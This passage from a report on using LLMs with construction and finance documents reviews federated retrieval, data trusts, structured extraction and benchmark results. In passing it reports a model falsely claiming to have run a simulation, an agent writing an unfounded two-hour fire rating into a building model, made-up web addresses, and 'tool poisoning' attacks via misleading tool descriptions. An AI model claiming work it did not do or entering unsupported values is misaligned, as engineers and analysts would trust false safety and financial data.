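Labelling a sentence is also much simpler than tracking a covenant through two amendments. The answers were unchecked, so the results are most relevant to level 3, but a bank can learn little from them about the error rate it should expect on its own loan files.

Federated retrieval is closer to what an engineer or analyst might want from an LLM. *Supercharging Federated Intelligence Retrieval* (Stripelis, Foley and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with four separate collections of medical text. A server sends each question to all four, and each returns its eight best passages. The server merges the lists by rank, with the top passage from each collection first, and gives the merged list to an LLM.

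In many earlier federated retrieval systems, the server's operator could read the retrieved passages. Stripelis and colleagues ran the server on confidential computing hardware to prevent this. Average answer times ranged from 25 to 48 seconds. The system answered 78% of medical exam questions correctly with a large model and 39% with a small one. The test shows that the design runs, but it didn't compare federated retrieval with pooling the documents or with using no documents. Stripelis and colleagues also work for a vendor, Flower Labs.

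The hardware protects documents from whoever runs the server, but not from the person searching them. If a contractor searches three competitors' archives for façade prices, the passage it needs contains the very prices those competitors want to keep secret. The question can be revealing too, as *Privacy-Aware Adaptive Client Selection for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) points out. Firms would still need to agree on who may ask what.

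Firms could also send model parameters instead of passages from their documents. In *FedMosaic* (2026), each document owner converts its documents into small add-ons for the model. The study left out methods that protect privacy by altering the prompt because they lost too much accuracy. *Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of the field, lists early uses in healthcare and finance but calls for tests of how much usefulness these systems lose when protected against a realistic attacker.

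### Sharing data in construction

Published trials of federated learning in construction have mostly used conventional models for safety tasks. For example, Zeng, Li and Antwi-Afari (2025), in *Federated Smart Work Package Framework with Triplet Loss for Mental Fatigue Monitoring*, used it to detect when crane operators are tired. Fatigue differs from person to person, and European privacy law makes it hard to collect operators' data in one place. Other researchers have tried federated learning on site photographs and data from workers' sensors. These tasks are quite different from training an LLM on several contractors' claims files.

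The UK construction industry has tried pooling data under an independent steward instead. In March 2020, the contractor Sir Robert McAlpine announced that it was working with more than 60 companies on a Construction Data Trust, which would analyse anonymised project data. Companies could use the data only if they contributed some of their own, according to the contractor's *Join the Construction Data Trust* (2020).

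The trust became a separate legal entity that holds the data for its members. Construction Management reported that its first project data came from eight clients and contractors, including Landsec, Mace and Skanska. More than 60 companies had shown interest, so firms seem more willing to support data sharing than to contribute their own data, though a new scheme might reasonably start small.

A large client can avoid some of this difficulty because it already receives data from many contractors. The RICS Construction Journal describes a platform that analyses design and construction activity across projects for the UK's Department for Transport and its partners.

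### Why firms hold back

The National Infrastructure Commission estimated that more data sharing across UK infrastructure could bring £7 billion a year in benefits, according to GIRI's *Introducing the Construction Data Trust* (2021). An individual firm may still lose money by taking part, even if that estimate is right.

Suppose each of ten contractors must spend £50,000 to put its records into a common format, and each firm's records are worth £10,000 to every contractor that can use them, including the firm itself. If all ten take part, each spends £50,000 and receives data worth £100,000. But if the data is open to everyone, a firm's own contribution adds only £10,000 to what it receives, so it does better to let the others pay. The data trust removes this incentive by giving access only to contributors. However, the first firm to join still spends £50,000 for access to only its own data,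 and members don't break even until there are five of them.

Something similar happened to IFC, the open format for building models. Ersoz and colleagues attribute its decades of disappointing results mostly to economics, because individual firms bear the cost of shared definitions that benefit everyone, and companies that work together for one project have little reason to invest in the next. They warn that newer standards for connecting AI agents to data could stall too unless clients require them or software platforms reward their use. They suggest starting with public data that several professions already use, such as planning and land records.

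Even banks, which deal with each other for decades, disagree on definitions. *New Forum Wants Banks Speaking the Same Fraud Language* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the US payments industry has plenty of fraud data but no agreement on what it means, and that a standards body is trying to fix this. If one bank counts a customer tricked into sending money as a fraud victim and another records an ordinary authorised payment, federated averaging trains the shared model on contradictory examples. The contradiction is hard to spot because nobody sees both banks' records.

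In June 2026, guidance from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, encouraged banks to exchange fraud signals in real time (PYMNTS's *FinCEN Pushes Banks to Share More Fraud Signals* (2026)). Construction firms have no comparable push from the authorities, and they worry about exposing their prices. Pinsent Masons' *How to collaborate using construction data* describes data-sharing projects that collapsed within days because the parties thought they would have to reveal sensitive commercial information. Another Pinsent Masons article lists further obstacles, including software companies' exclusive rights over data, missing consent from third parties, and competition law. A shared model trained on rival contractors' current bids could help them coordinate prices, even if no bid left its owner's computers.

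Liability for a jointly trained model is also unsettled, and BIS lists it among the questions to resolve in real trials. Suppose three banks train a shared model to read covenants, and it wrongly flags one bank's borrower as in default. That bank is responsible to the borrower under the credit agreement. It might want to recover its loss from whichever bank supplied bad training data, but averaging has blended the banks' contributions and secure aggregation has hidden them. A simple solution is for the banks to agree in advance that each uses the model at its own risk, but this gives them less reason to trust a model that their competitors helped to train.

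### Do strong general models make shared data unnecessary?

Firms could skip much of this effort if general models keep improving. Ersoz and colleagues describe an alternative in which firms leave their data as it is and rely on models that can handle it. They note that earlier attempts to encode engineering knowledge for machines failed because the work was expensive, the results stopped matching practice, and the systems broke easily. A capable general model can now do some of that work cheaply, but it is still unclear whether this changes the economics.

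Results from federated fine-tuning give this view some support. *FlowerTune* (2025) compared open models fine-tuned this way for finance, medicine and other fields. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues observe that these models did much worse on demanding medical and financial tasks than the strongest proprietary or specialised systems, such as GPT-4. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and general models have improved a great deal since. A bank that spends a year organising a federation to improve a small model could find that a newer general model does the job better without any of the banks' data.

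For reading documents, the general model is probably the better investment. The stair door's rating is in the project's own addendum, and the debt limit is in the bank's own credit agreement. Ten other firms' documents might teach a model what such clauses usually look like, but a strong model has already been trained on many. Knowledge stored in parameters also goes out of date and can't be traced to a source.

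The case for shared data is much stronger when no firm has the answer in its own files. Some of these problems need only patterns or totals. An insurer with three claims for a rare type of façade failure can't estimate how often it happens, but federated learning or a shared table of counts could help. Other problems require matching individual records across firms. For example, a federated query can check whether a borrower has pledged the same invoice to two lenders without pooling the lenders' records. Following money through a chain of unknown accounts is harder, because the investigator doesn't know in advance which accounts to ask about. Aurora's results suggest that pooling transactions, with whatever encryption the law requires, still works best for this.

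Firms could also share the results of their checks on LLMs. Showing that an error rate is below 1% takes about 300 error-free checks, which is a lot of work for a small lender. Five lenders using the same model and settings could each check 60 randomly chosen covenants and share only the number checked and the number wrong. They could start with a spreadsheet, and they would reveal almost nothing about their borrowers. The combined figure would describe the group's loans as a whole, so a lender with unusually complicated agreements would still need its own test.

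## Does turning documents into structured data make the answers more reliable?

Structured data makes a model's answers easier to check, and usually more accurate if the fields are complete and consistently named. It helps most with questions that span hundreds of items, such as which doors in a building have the wrong fire rating. But software or a person first has to read the documents correctly, because a query over wrong data gives a wrong answer that still looks reliable.

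### From a page to a query

The simplest way to use an LLM on a PDF is to attach the file and ask a question. The model finds the relevant passages, interprets them and writes an answer in one go. A pipeline splits this work into steps. For the stair door from the earlier example, they would be roughly:

1. **Read the page.** Software copies the text from a searchable PDF, or recognises the characters in a scan.
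2. **Find tables and symbols.** It locates the door schedule and the arcs that mark swinging doors on the plan.
3. **Extract fields.** It takes each door's tag, location and fire rating.
4. **Link them to a schema.** A schema is a fixed list of fields with defined meanings. "FR" on one sheet and "Rating (min)" on another both go into a single field for the fire rating in minutes.
5. **Validate.** Rules reject a rating of 900 minutes and flag any door that appears on the plan but not in the schedule.
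6. **Query.** The LLM turns the user's question into a query, and ordinary database software runs it.

An LLM often does much of the extraction too. Unlike the direct method, extraction produces a table that people and software can inspect before anyone asks a question.

The table has to hold all three ratings for the stair door (60, 90 and 45 minutes), each with its source, date and rank in the contract. A query can then list every door in the building with conflicting ratings. The 90-minute rating is the hardest to enter because the addendum raises the rating for "all stair doors" without listing their tags, so someone has to work out which doors that includes.

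For the debt covenant, each limit and each definition of earnings becomes a row with a start and end date. If the analyst asks about a date after the year of relief, the software picks the 4.0 cap and the amended definition and calculates the ratio as 3.9. The bank can rerun the same query every quarter.

### What a reviewer can check

Suppose an engineer asks which stair doors are rated below 90 minutes, and the model writes this query:

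`SELECT tag, rating FROM doors WHERE location = 'stair' AND rating < 90`

Someone with a little training can read a database query and see which table it searches and what it looks for. The query also gives the same result every time it runs on the same data. If the model instead reads the PDF and replies that doors D-014 and D-022 fall short, the engineer can easily check those two doors, but has to read the whole schedule to confirm that no others fall short.

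Ersoz and colleagues rate generated queries as highly verifiable and answers from retrieved text as moderately verifiable. In their description, the model proposes a query and a formal program determines what runs.

The query above also mistakenly leaves out every stair door that has no rating, because in SQL, the standard language for databases, a comparison with a blank value never counts as true. These may be the doors the engineer most needs to know about. The query runs without an error message, and a reviewer who doesn't know SQL well would probably approve it.

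| Where the error enters | Fire door | Debt covenant | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Software reads 90 as 60 on a poor scan | It misses the words "in thousands" above a table | Compare a second reading; test the totals |
| Missing data | The rating is blank | Nobody loaded the second amendment | Require the field; count the amendments |
| Outdated version | The data predates the addendum | The 4.5 cap has no end date | Store dates and status with every value |
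| Wrong query | It skips blank ratings | It applies today's cap to last year's accounts | Run it on cases with known answers |

Extraction errors also persist until someone corrects them. The door schedule in the earlier example had 4,800 entries, so software that reads 99.5% of them correctly still gets about 24 wrong, and every later query that uses those entries repeats the errors. Corrections persist too, whereas a model that rereads the PDF for each question can read an entry correctly once and misread it the next time.

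### How well models read drawings

Models read the words on a drawing much better than the symbols. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models could count doors, windows, bedrooms and toilets on 120 floor plans. Gemini 3 Pro, the best overall, counted doors correctly on 39% of the plans and windows on 34%. It counted bedrooms correctly on 89% and toilets on 82%, probably because plans often label those rooms in words. In a separate test of 192 questions about 21 drawings, the top models answered up to 95% of the text-reading questions correctly.

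Some of the miscounts may come from the test's rules, which count a double door as two doors and a sliding closet door as none. The models also date from late 2025, and newer ones are better at reading images. But each question involved a single image, so the test didn't cover following a reference from a plan to a detail on another sheet.

The more recent *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on everyday images instead of drawings. It used 544 tasks that most people can do easily, such as counting the mugs in a picture that aren't steaming, in groups of four close variants. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to get all four variants right four times each.

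A model's score falls quickly when it must answer the same question correctly several times. If it answers correctly in five of six tries, its single-try accuracy is 83%. But only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four of those tries contain no error, so its score is 33% when four tries must all be correct. A firm that extracts 600 door ratings needs the model to be consistently correct.

Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers. Models most often misjudged a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). Many of the miscounts were off by one.

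Giving the models more time to reason did little to improve how accurately they read images. Kelly and colleagues compared each model's highest reasoning setting with its low one, using the strict measure that requires repeated success. Scores rose by an average of 28.5 points on tasks with strict written constraints, but only 5.7 points on reading text and symbols in images and 1.9 points on counting objects. A contractor therefore can't expect more reasoning to correct a wrong door count.

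Having a model read the page twice can catch some errors, but not all. About half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from questions that a model sometimes got right, and a second reading could expose those errors. The rest came from questions that it got wrong on all six tries. Switching to another company's model doesn't always help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant of one spatial task. *HumanSightBench* (2026) found a similar pattern. Before its latest update added GPT-6 Astra, all eight models had failed the same 16% of its 2,876 visual items in all three runs.

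These failure rates don't carry over directly to drawings because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, most of their images were AI-generated, and the models had no tools for zooming in or running code. The order of difficulty is more useful to a firm than the percentages. A model could reasonably read ratings from a clear door schedule at level 2, where a professional checks every entry, but it is poorly suited to counting doors from the plan at level 3, where most of the counts would go unchecked.

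### Asking questions of a building model

A firm that has the designer's building information model can skip the page-reading steps, but its LLM still needs a way to access the file. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting LLMs to outside data and tools. An MCP server is a program that connects to a data source and gives the LLM a list of things it can read or do there. The firm can then change its LLM without rebuilding the connection.

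In *MCP4IFC*, Nithyanantham, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2025) built such a server for IFC files, with more than 50 tools. The LLM first receives each tool's name, description and input format. When a user asks a question, the LLM picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The server checks the request, and building-model software carries it out. The LLM then reads the result and takes another step if needed. If no tool fits, it can write code, which it did more often than it used any ready-made tool.

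Nithyanantham and colleagues tested the system on 65 questions about a two-family house and checked the answers by hand.

| Type of question | Questions | GPT-5 mini correct | Claude Sonnet 4.5 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a stored value | 27 | 25 | 21 |
| Count, add up or calculate | 16 | 7 | 7 |
| The file lacks the information | 22 | 22 | 21 |

Both LLMs failed more than half of the questions that needed counting or calculation. Software did the arithmetic, but the LLMs had to select the right objects and write the right code. The near-perfect scores in the last row are less impressive than they look, because some of those questions invited an estimate and the researchers counted partly correct answers as correct. Both LLMs are also more than a year old.

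Real building models vary much more than a single house would suggest. Hellin, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,027 questions about 37 IFC files from 21 projects for *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration*. IFC has a standard attribute for a door's overall width, but the files also recorded widths under "Width", "Rough Width", "NominalWidth" and, in German models, "Breite (B)". A commercial checking program found from 0 to 4,262 issues per project, including missing attributes and misclassified components.

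Hellin and colleagues compared two ways of querying these files. In one, the LLM wrote code once, software ran it, and the LLM answered from the result. In the other, the LLM could look at the result and write more code, so if a file had no "Width", it might search for "Breite" instead. The second method did significantly better with both LLMs they tested, with or without extra documentation and tools.

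The answers are still far from reliable. Foundamental's *Machine-interpretable AEC* (2026), an essay from an investment firm about architecture, engineering and construction, puts accuracy on these questions at around 57%. Hellin and colleagues cite a system that reached 97% on data in Brick, a standardised format for building equipment. The questions and LLMs were different, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure the value of standardisation, but it fits the idea that consistent names make queries much easier to write.

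### When the code runs but the check is wrong

Firms would also like to check a design against the building code automatically. In *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025) had LLMs turn 12 rules into scripts for Revit, a widely used design program. They ran the scripts on models of a house and an office building. When a script failed, they sent the error message back to the LLM and tried again.

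They compared eight LLMs and AI products on five of the rules. Grok did best, with an average success rate of 76.7%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and ChatGPT 4.0 eventually produced a working script for every rule, but needed so many corrections that their rates were 23.7% and 13.2%. Two products never produced a working script. All of these LLMs are old now, and current ones write much better code.

A more lasting problem is that the researchers counted a script as successful if it ran without errors, and didn't systematically compare its results with an expert's. One rule required the house's exit door to be at least 36 inches wide. The script checked every door and marked ordinary 30-inch doors as violations. An architect would spot this quickly, but could more easily miss the opposite mistake, where a script skips the real exit and doesn't report that it's too narrow.

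Madireddy and colleagues also had an LLM write a prose report on door widths. The report described three doors as 0.70 metres wide, then recommended replacing the doors that were 0.78 metres wide. A reviewer can trace the mistake in the script to the line that collects the doors, but nothing in the report explains where 0.78 came from.

For level 2 use, the reviewer should therefore check the script's logic as well as its results. Before moving to level 3, a firm could run each script on a small test building with known violations, including a blank field and an exit door that is too narrow. Once a script passes, the firm can reuse it on other projects that follow the same naming rules.

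Tools that can edit the building model raise the stakes to level 4. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed all eight editing tasks that Nithyanantham and colleagues set it, including one to give every floor slab a two-hour fire rating. Nothing in the task established that the slabs had that rating, but a later query would return "2HR" as if an engineer had decided it. A firm can avoid this by giving question-answering tools read-only access.

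MCP doesn't solve the problem of trust between firms either. Ersoz and colleagues point out that the protocol provides no way to determine whose version of the data is current. They also cite research on "tool poisoning", in which a misleading description of a tool influences how an agent uses it.

### Tagged company accounts

Listed companies already publish much of their financial data in structured form. The US Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring this in 2009, in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Each figure has a tag that records what it measures, the company, the period and the unit. The newer version, Inline XBRL, puts the tags in the document investors read, so the tagged data and the readable figures are less likely to become inconsistent than a drawing and a building model.

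With tagged accounts, software can request a company's revenue for 2025 in dollars and get one number. To get it from a PDF, the software has to find the right row, choose between the columns for 2025 and 2024, convert the figures from millions, and treat numbers in brackets as negative. Accounts offer a good test of the extraction, because items should add up to their totals and assets should equal liabilities plus equity. This test catches most misread digits but not swapped columns, because last year's accounts balance too.

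Tagged data can also be wrong or inconsistent. Companies sometimes report a figure with the wrong sign or scale. They can also create their own tags when no standard one fits, so two companies may use different tags for similar costs, much as architects use different names for a door's width. An analyst comparing 500 companies should therefore expect some gaps and false matches even if every query is correct.

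Choosing the right figures is a large part of the difficulty. In FinQA (Chen et al., 2021), a set of 8,281 questions about company reports, models had to use a page's text and table to write a short program, which software then ran. The best model got 61% right, compared with 91% for finance experts. Today's models are far stronger, but the format is still useful because a reviewer can see, for example, which two figures the program divided.

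XBRL helps little with the debt covenant, because a private borrower usually files no tagged accounts and the credit agreement defines earnings in its own way, which no standard tag matches. The bank has to extract the terms from the agreement. It can then combine them with the borrower's figures, provided someone has confirmed that the restructuring costs qualify under the second amendment.

### Prepare the data first, or let the model read the files?

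Ersoz and colleagues propose six conditions for judging whether a source is ready for an agent to use. The table shows their ratings of building models and contracts.

| Condition | What it asks | Building models | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-readability | Can software retrieve a specific item? | High | Low |
| Semantic explicitness | Does the source state its meaning or only imply it? | Moderate | Low |
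| Provenance and versioning | Is it clear where the data came from and which version is current? | Moderate | High |
| Granularity | Can the agent get information at the level of detail it needs? | Single elements | Single clauses |
| Update cadence | Does the source reflect the present? | Irregular updates | Static |
| Access control | Can the firm enforce permissions when an agent asks? | Low | Moderate |

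The main argument for preparing data first is that a firm can then test a field against rules, correct it once and record who approved it. Ersoz and colleagues also found that every system demonstrated in the studies they reviewed had to prepare its own data before its agents could act. Foundamental recommends processing drawings and models into a cleaner form, then leaving calculations to conventional software, although its essay begins by arguing that AI can now work with construction data in its "native messiness". Foundamental invests in this field, so it has an interest in there being products to build.

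The opposing view is that firms should leave their files as they are and rely on more capable models. Its supporters can cite the failed attempts to encode engineering knowledge described earlier, and Hellin and colleagues' results also lend some support. Extra documentation raised the score of the weaker of their two LLMs by 4.9 points, but none of the added documentation or tools changed the stronger one's score by more than 0.6 points. A firm that had spent months writing those aids would have gained almost nothing from them after upgrading to the stronger LLM.

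Models' ability to interpret images is also improving fast. On the strict measure in *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. If a firm hires people to type in door schedules today, a model may be able to do that work well next year.

However, results from better models still need to be checkable. The LLMs in Hellin and colleagues' study wrote code to handle unfamiliar files, but those files were already structured. With a PDF, a capable model could similarly build a table for the question, query it, and show the reviewer the table and the query. Preparation would take much less work, but someone would still have to confirm the values before relying on them.

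Reading the documents more accurately also can't settle a question that nobody has decided, such as which of the stair door's three ratings applies. If the schema allows only one number, the software has to guess. The schema should therefore let the field record "conflict" or "not yet decided", and keep both separate from a blank.

Whether structuring the data is worth the effort depends largely on how often people will use it. Suppose checking the ratings of 600 doors takes a minute each, or 10 hours in total. If an answer taken directly from the PDFs takes five minutes to check and one from the checked table takes one minute, the firm recovers those 10 hours after 150 questions. A contractor could easily ask that many on a three-year hospital project, but probably not on a small shop refit. Each addendum requires more checking, so it makes sense to start with the few fields that people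 ask about often and where errors do the most harm, such as fire ratings and debt limits.

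## Do added retrieval, tools and checks make the model reliable at this work?

Added search and calculation tools can make a model much more accurate, mainly when it would otherwise lack the right document or state a number without calculating it. None of the tests below shows a model reliable enough for engineers or analysts to stop checking its work. Extra training seems to help less as models improve, while the benefit of giving a model the right documents has held up better. Almost all of this evidence comes from benchmarks rather than live projects.

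### What each part is for

Domain scaffolding is what a firm or software vendor builds around a model for one field of work. Each part targets a different failure.

| Part | Failure it targets | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The model has never seen the document | It finds the addendum on stair doors | It misses a passage that uses different words |
| Fine-tuning | The model doesn't know the field's terms or conventions | It learns how door schedules abbreviate ratings | What it learned goes out of date |
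| Calculation tools | The model writes a plausible number without working it out | Software divides net debt by earnings | The inputs or the formula are wrong |
| Fixed steps | The model skips part of the task | It must read every amendment before quoting a limit | A case arises that the steps don't cover |
| A second model that checks | The first model makes a careless error | It compares the quoted limit with the clause | Both models misread the clause |
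| Rule-based validators | A value is impossible or inconsistent | A rule rejects a rating of 900 minutes | A wrong value is plausible, such as 60 instead of 90 |
| Refusal | The model guesses without evidence | It reports that no page gives a rating | It declines questions it could have answered |

Retrieval software ranks passages by how well they match the question and gives the top few to the model. A simple ranking method counts matching words and gives rare words more weight. One common weight is ln(N/(n + 1)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In a project manual with 1,000 passages, "door" might appear in 900 and get a weight of about 0.1, while the tag "D-014" might appear in three and get about 5.5.

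A search for the door tag D-014 finds the door schedule but could miss an addendum that lists no tags. Ranking passages by meaning might find the addendum but could also confuse D-014 with D-041.

*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models and Evaluating Retrieval Methods for Improved Question Answering* (Aqib, Hamza and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of searching Canada's national building code, using 1,436 questions that a model had generated from the code. Elasticsearch, a search engine that matches words, scored slightly higher than the methods based on meaning. But the scores measured how closely the passages each method returned resembled the right one, so they don't show how often it found the right one.

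Calculation tools and validators catch different errors. In one question in *CEQuest* (Wu, Wang and Liu, 2025), a slab needed 5.33 cubic yards of concrete. Three of the five models tested, including GPT-4.1, chose 5 as the amount to order because it was the nearest whole number. Professional estimators round up, since a contractor that orders 5 will run out. A validation rule that always rounds concrete orders up would have fixed this error, but a calculator wouldn't have.

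A second model helps most when its errors are independent of the first model's. If three independent checkers are each right 90% of the time, their majority verdict is right about 97% of the time. But the image tests described earlier showed that models from different companies can make the same mistakes. When they do, a vote adds little. Ersoz and colleagues warn that agreement among agents can amplify an error instead of correcting it.

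When a model declines to answer some questions, it makes fewer errors but may also withhold correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 10 wrong. If it instead declines 20 of them, including 8 it would have got wrong, its error rate on the questions it answers falls from 10% to 2.5%, but it also withholds 12 right answers. A vendor can therefore make a tool look more accurate by having it decline more often, so a buyer should ask for both the error rate and the share of questions declined.

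### Reliability is more than average accuracy

A model is reliable at a task if it gets the task right every time, including on ordinary variants such as a reworded question or a different door. A model can have high average accuracy (the share of its answers that are right) without being reliable.

Suppose two tools each answer 90% of questions about a door schedule correctly. The steady tool is always right about the same 90% of doors and always wrong about the rest, perhaps because those parts of the scan are blurred. The erratic tool has a 90% chance of being right each time it is asked about any door. If an engineer asks about every door four times, the steady tool is right all four times for 90% of the doors, and the erratic tool for about 66% (0.9⁴).

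If a model's chance of answering question i correctly is pᵢ, its average accuracy is the mean of pᵢ. Its average chance of answering a question correctly k times in a row is the mean of pᵢᵏ, assuming the tries are independent.

As with the image tasks, a second reading would expose many of the erratic tool's errors but none of the steady tool's.

Small changes in a question can affect real models too. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation*, gave 12 models 400 multiple-choice questions about Hong Kong's fire code. Two of the models ran both with and without extra reasoning, making 14 set-ups. Accuracy fell in 12 of the 14 set-ups when the prompt didn't mention Hong Kong, a detail that an architect who has worked there for years could easily leave out. Grok-4 dropped from 90% to about 84%, and Claude Opus 4.5 from 86% to about 81%.

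A model can also state a fact correctly when asked directly and then get it wrong in a longer task. *AECBench* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that correctly gave the earthquake design intensity for a district of Wuhan as 6 degrees in answer to a question, but used 7 when it wrote a full design proposal for a building in the same district. A firm that tested the model only with short questions would have missed this error.

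Partial credit can also hide unreliable work. *Investor's Last Exam* (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash on 27 financial research tasks, with tools for searching documents and running calculations. The model averaged 59.9% with partial credit, but met every requirement on only 12 tasks (44.4%). The same model also graded the answers. Neither score shows whether the model would succeed on those 12 tasks again.

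### How errors compound

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to turn a set of project documents into an order for doors, and each step succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, all 20 steps succeed about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). For the whole job to succeed 99% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99.95% of the time.

Failures are rarely independent, though. The agent completes at most 99% of projects, which happens if all the failures fall on the same 1%, such as those with illegible scans. It completes at least 80%, which happens if no project has more than one failure.

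Checks between steps can make a long job more reliable than the agent's error rate per step would suggest. Suppose an agent fails about 1% of the steps in a 20-step job, a check catches 90% of those failures, and the agent repeats each step until it passes. About one accepted step in 1,000 is then wrong, and the whole job succeeds about 98% of the time.

That result assumes that a repeated step has an independent 99% chance of success, which isn't true if the model misreads the same blurred digit every time. Comparing the door schedule with the specification is a better check, because an error in one document is less likely to appear in the other.

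Some errors also do no harm. If an agent gets a door's colour wrong while compiling fire ratings, the ratings can still be right. A firm therefore can't work out an agent's error rate just by multiplying the accuracies of its steps, and has to test the whole job.

### Calculation tools in structural engineering

Engineers use structural reliability analysis to estimate how likely part of a structure is to fail, given uncertainty about loads, materials and dimensions. They write a formula g for the safety margin, then calculate the probability that g is zero or less. For a slender column, g = π²EI/L² − P, which is the load that would buckle the column minus the load P it carries. E is the stiffness of the steel, I depends on the shape of the cross section, and L is the column's length.

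Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework*, built a system that estimates a structure's probability of failure from a written description. One LLM agent extracts the variables and the formula. Another recommends a type of method, which the user can accept or change, and a third writes the code. Ordinary software, not an LLM, then runs the code to calculate the failure probability, and a fourth agent explains the result. A fifth agent directs the user's requests to the others.

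The researchers tested the system on 20 problems they had written, using open-weight Gemma 4 models, and compared it with direct answers from the main model. The median error in the failure probability was 3.8% for the system and 76.6% for the direct answers. Errors exceeded 50% on two problems with the system and on 12 with direct answers. One direct answer included the sentence "Running this simulation yields the following approximate values", although the model could not run a simulation.

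The comparison shows that running code helps, but not whether the five agents add anything beyond that. The model that answered directly had no tools, and its reasoning mode was off. A single model with the same solver software might have done just as well, and many commercial products already let a model run code. Jeon and colleagues didn't test that setup or any of the strongest commercial models.

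The system's worst result is the most relevant to a firm considering level 3, where staff check only a sample. It calculated a bridge girder's failure probability as 0.12%, when the reference answer was 2.3%, about 19 times higher. It had used a quick method that treats the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions as flat, which is inaccurate when the boundary is strongly curved. The code ran without an error, and the direct answer was closer to the reference answer. The system lets the user refine such a result once, but the researchers didn't test whether this would have fixed it.

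The test also shows that multiplying step accuracies can understate the system's reliability. In a separate test, the agent that recommends a method matched the reference choice on only 13 of the 20 problems, but only five of the system's final answers were off by more than 20%. This is because a slower method than necessary still gives a good answer, and the quick method is often close enough.

### Search tools for construction documents

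*AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) reports a with-and-without test that is closer to the fire door example. Its 196 tasks use real drawings, specifications and other documents from public-sector projects. Experts had planted errors in many of these, such as swapped specification values or references to the wrong drawing.

Four models (GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) ran as agents on the tasks, first with ordinary software for reading PDFs and then with added tools that supplied extracted text, page layouts and links between sheets. The table shows the four models' average scores out of 100 on six of the nine types of task.

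| Task | Number of tasks | Ordinary tools | Added tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a technical question about a detail | 14 | 46 | 79 |
| Find the right file, sheet and detail | 12 | 75 | 94 |
| Find conflicts between specifications and drawings | 16 | 39 | 59 |
| Check a contractor's submittal | 36 | 13 | 19 |
| Find references that lead nowhere | 51 | 75 | 72 |
| Find every reference to a given detail | 24 | 71 | 71 |

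The added tools helped most when the agent's main difficulty was finding the right page, and much less when it had to follow every reference in a set of drawings or trace a line from a note to the part it describes.

Finding conflicts between specifications and drawings is essentially the same problem as the door with three ratings. A rise from 39 to 59 is large, but an agent with that score would still miss or misreport many conflicts. At level 1, it could suggest places for an engineer to check, but a contractor couldn't treat an empty list as proof that there were no conflicts.

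A submittal is a package showing the architect what a contractor plans to install, so checking one requires judgment as well as search. No model scored above 23.1. The agents tended to report too many problems, and a reviewer would need time to dismiss the many false ones.

The smaller differences may be noise, because each model tried each task only once. With 14 tasks of a given type, one changed answer can move a model's score by about seven points. Some of the reported differences are also inconsistent. For checking notes against drawings, the report's text gives an average fall of 3.6 points, but the scores in its table give a rise of about the same size. Three of the four researchers work for Nomic, the company that makes the added tools. The team released the tasks and code, so others can repeat the test.

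### Tools for finance agents

In 2023, FinanceBench tested GPT-4 Turbo on 150 questions about company filings. The model answered 9% correctly without any documents, 19% when it had to search a shared collection of filings, 50% when it searched only the right filing, and 85% when it was given the right page. Most of its failures therefore came from not finding the evidence rather than from misreading it.

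Such questions are easy for current models. For *FrontierFinance*, Zhang, Koyluoglu and colleagues (2026) wrote 220 harder requests that resemble an investment analyst's work, such as comparing what four power companies have said about demand over the past year. Experts listed the points a good answer should contain, an average of 52.5 per request. Three LLMs decided by majority vote whether each answer contained each point.

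Three models took the test twice, once with only their built-in web search and once with six tools that included company filings, share prices and a calculator.

| Model | Points met with web search | Points met with finance tools | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.0% | 45.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT 5.5 | 20.7% | 43.5% | 22.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.7% | 30.5% | −0.2 |

Gemini and Opus both made about 16 tool calls per request, so using the tools often wasn't enough. The gains also came with an increase in Opus's average cost from $1.47 to $2.61 per request, and in its average time from 54 to 156 seconds.

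Zhang and colleagues' results don't clearly support their conclusion that the scaffolding matters more than the model. With the same finance tools, nine models scored between 30.5% and 49.2%, a range nearly as wide as the largest gain from adding the tools. The highest score, 56.0%, came from an in-house system from Samaya, the company that ran the test. That system combines custom models with custom tools, so its lead can't be attributed to scaffolding alone.

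These scores mostly measure how complete an answer is. An answer that meets 45% of the points may contain no false statements, because a missing fact lowers the score just as a wrong one does. *AgenticFinBench*, described earlier, counted false claims and gave much more reassuring figures for the best agents. An analyst at level 2 needs both measures, since a report can be accurate in every sentence and still omit a crucial amendment.

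The tools also introduced new kinds of failure. About 27% of the pages Claude Fable 5 tried to open were on websites that hadn't appeared in its earlier searches. The model produced these addresses from memory, and they failed more often than addresses it had found by searching, partly because some didn't exist. Limiting the model to addresses from its search results or an approved list would prevent many of these errors.

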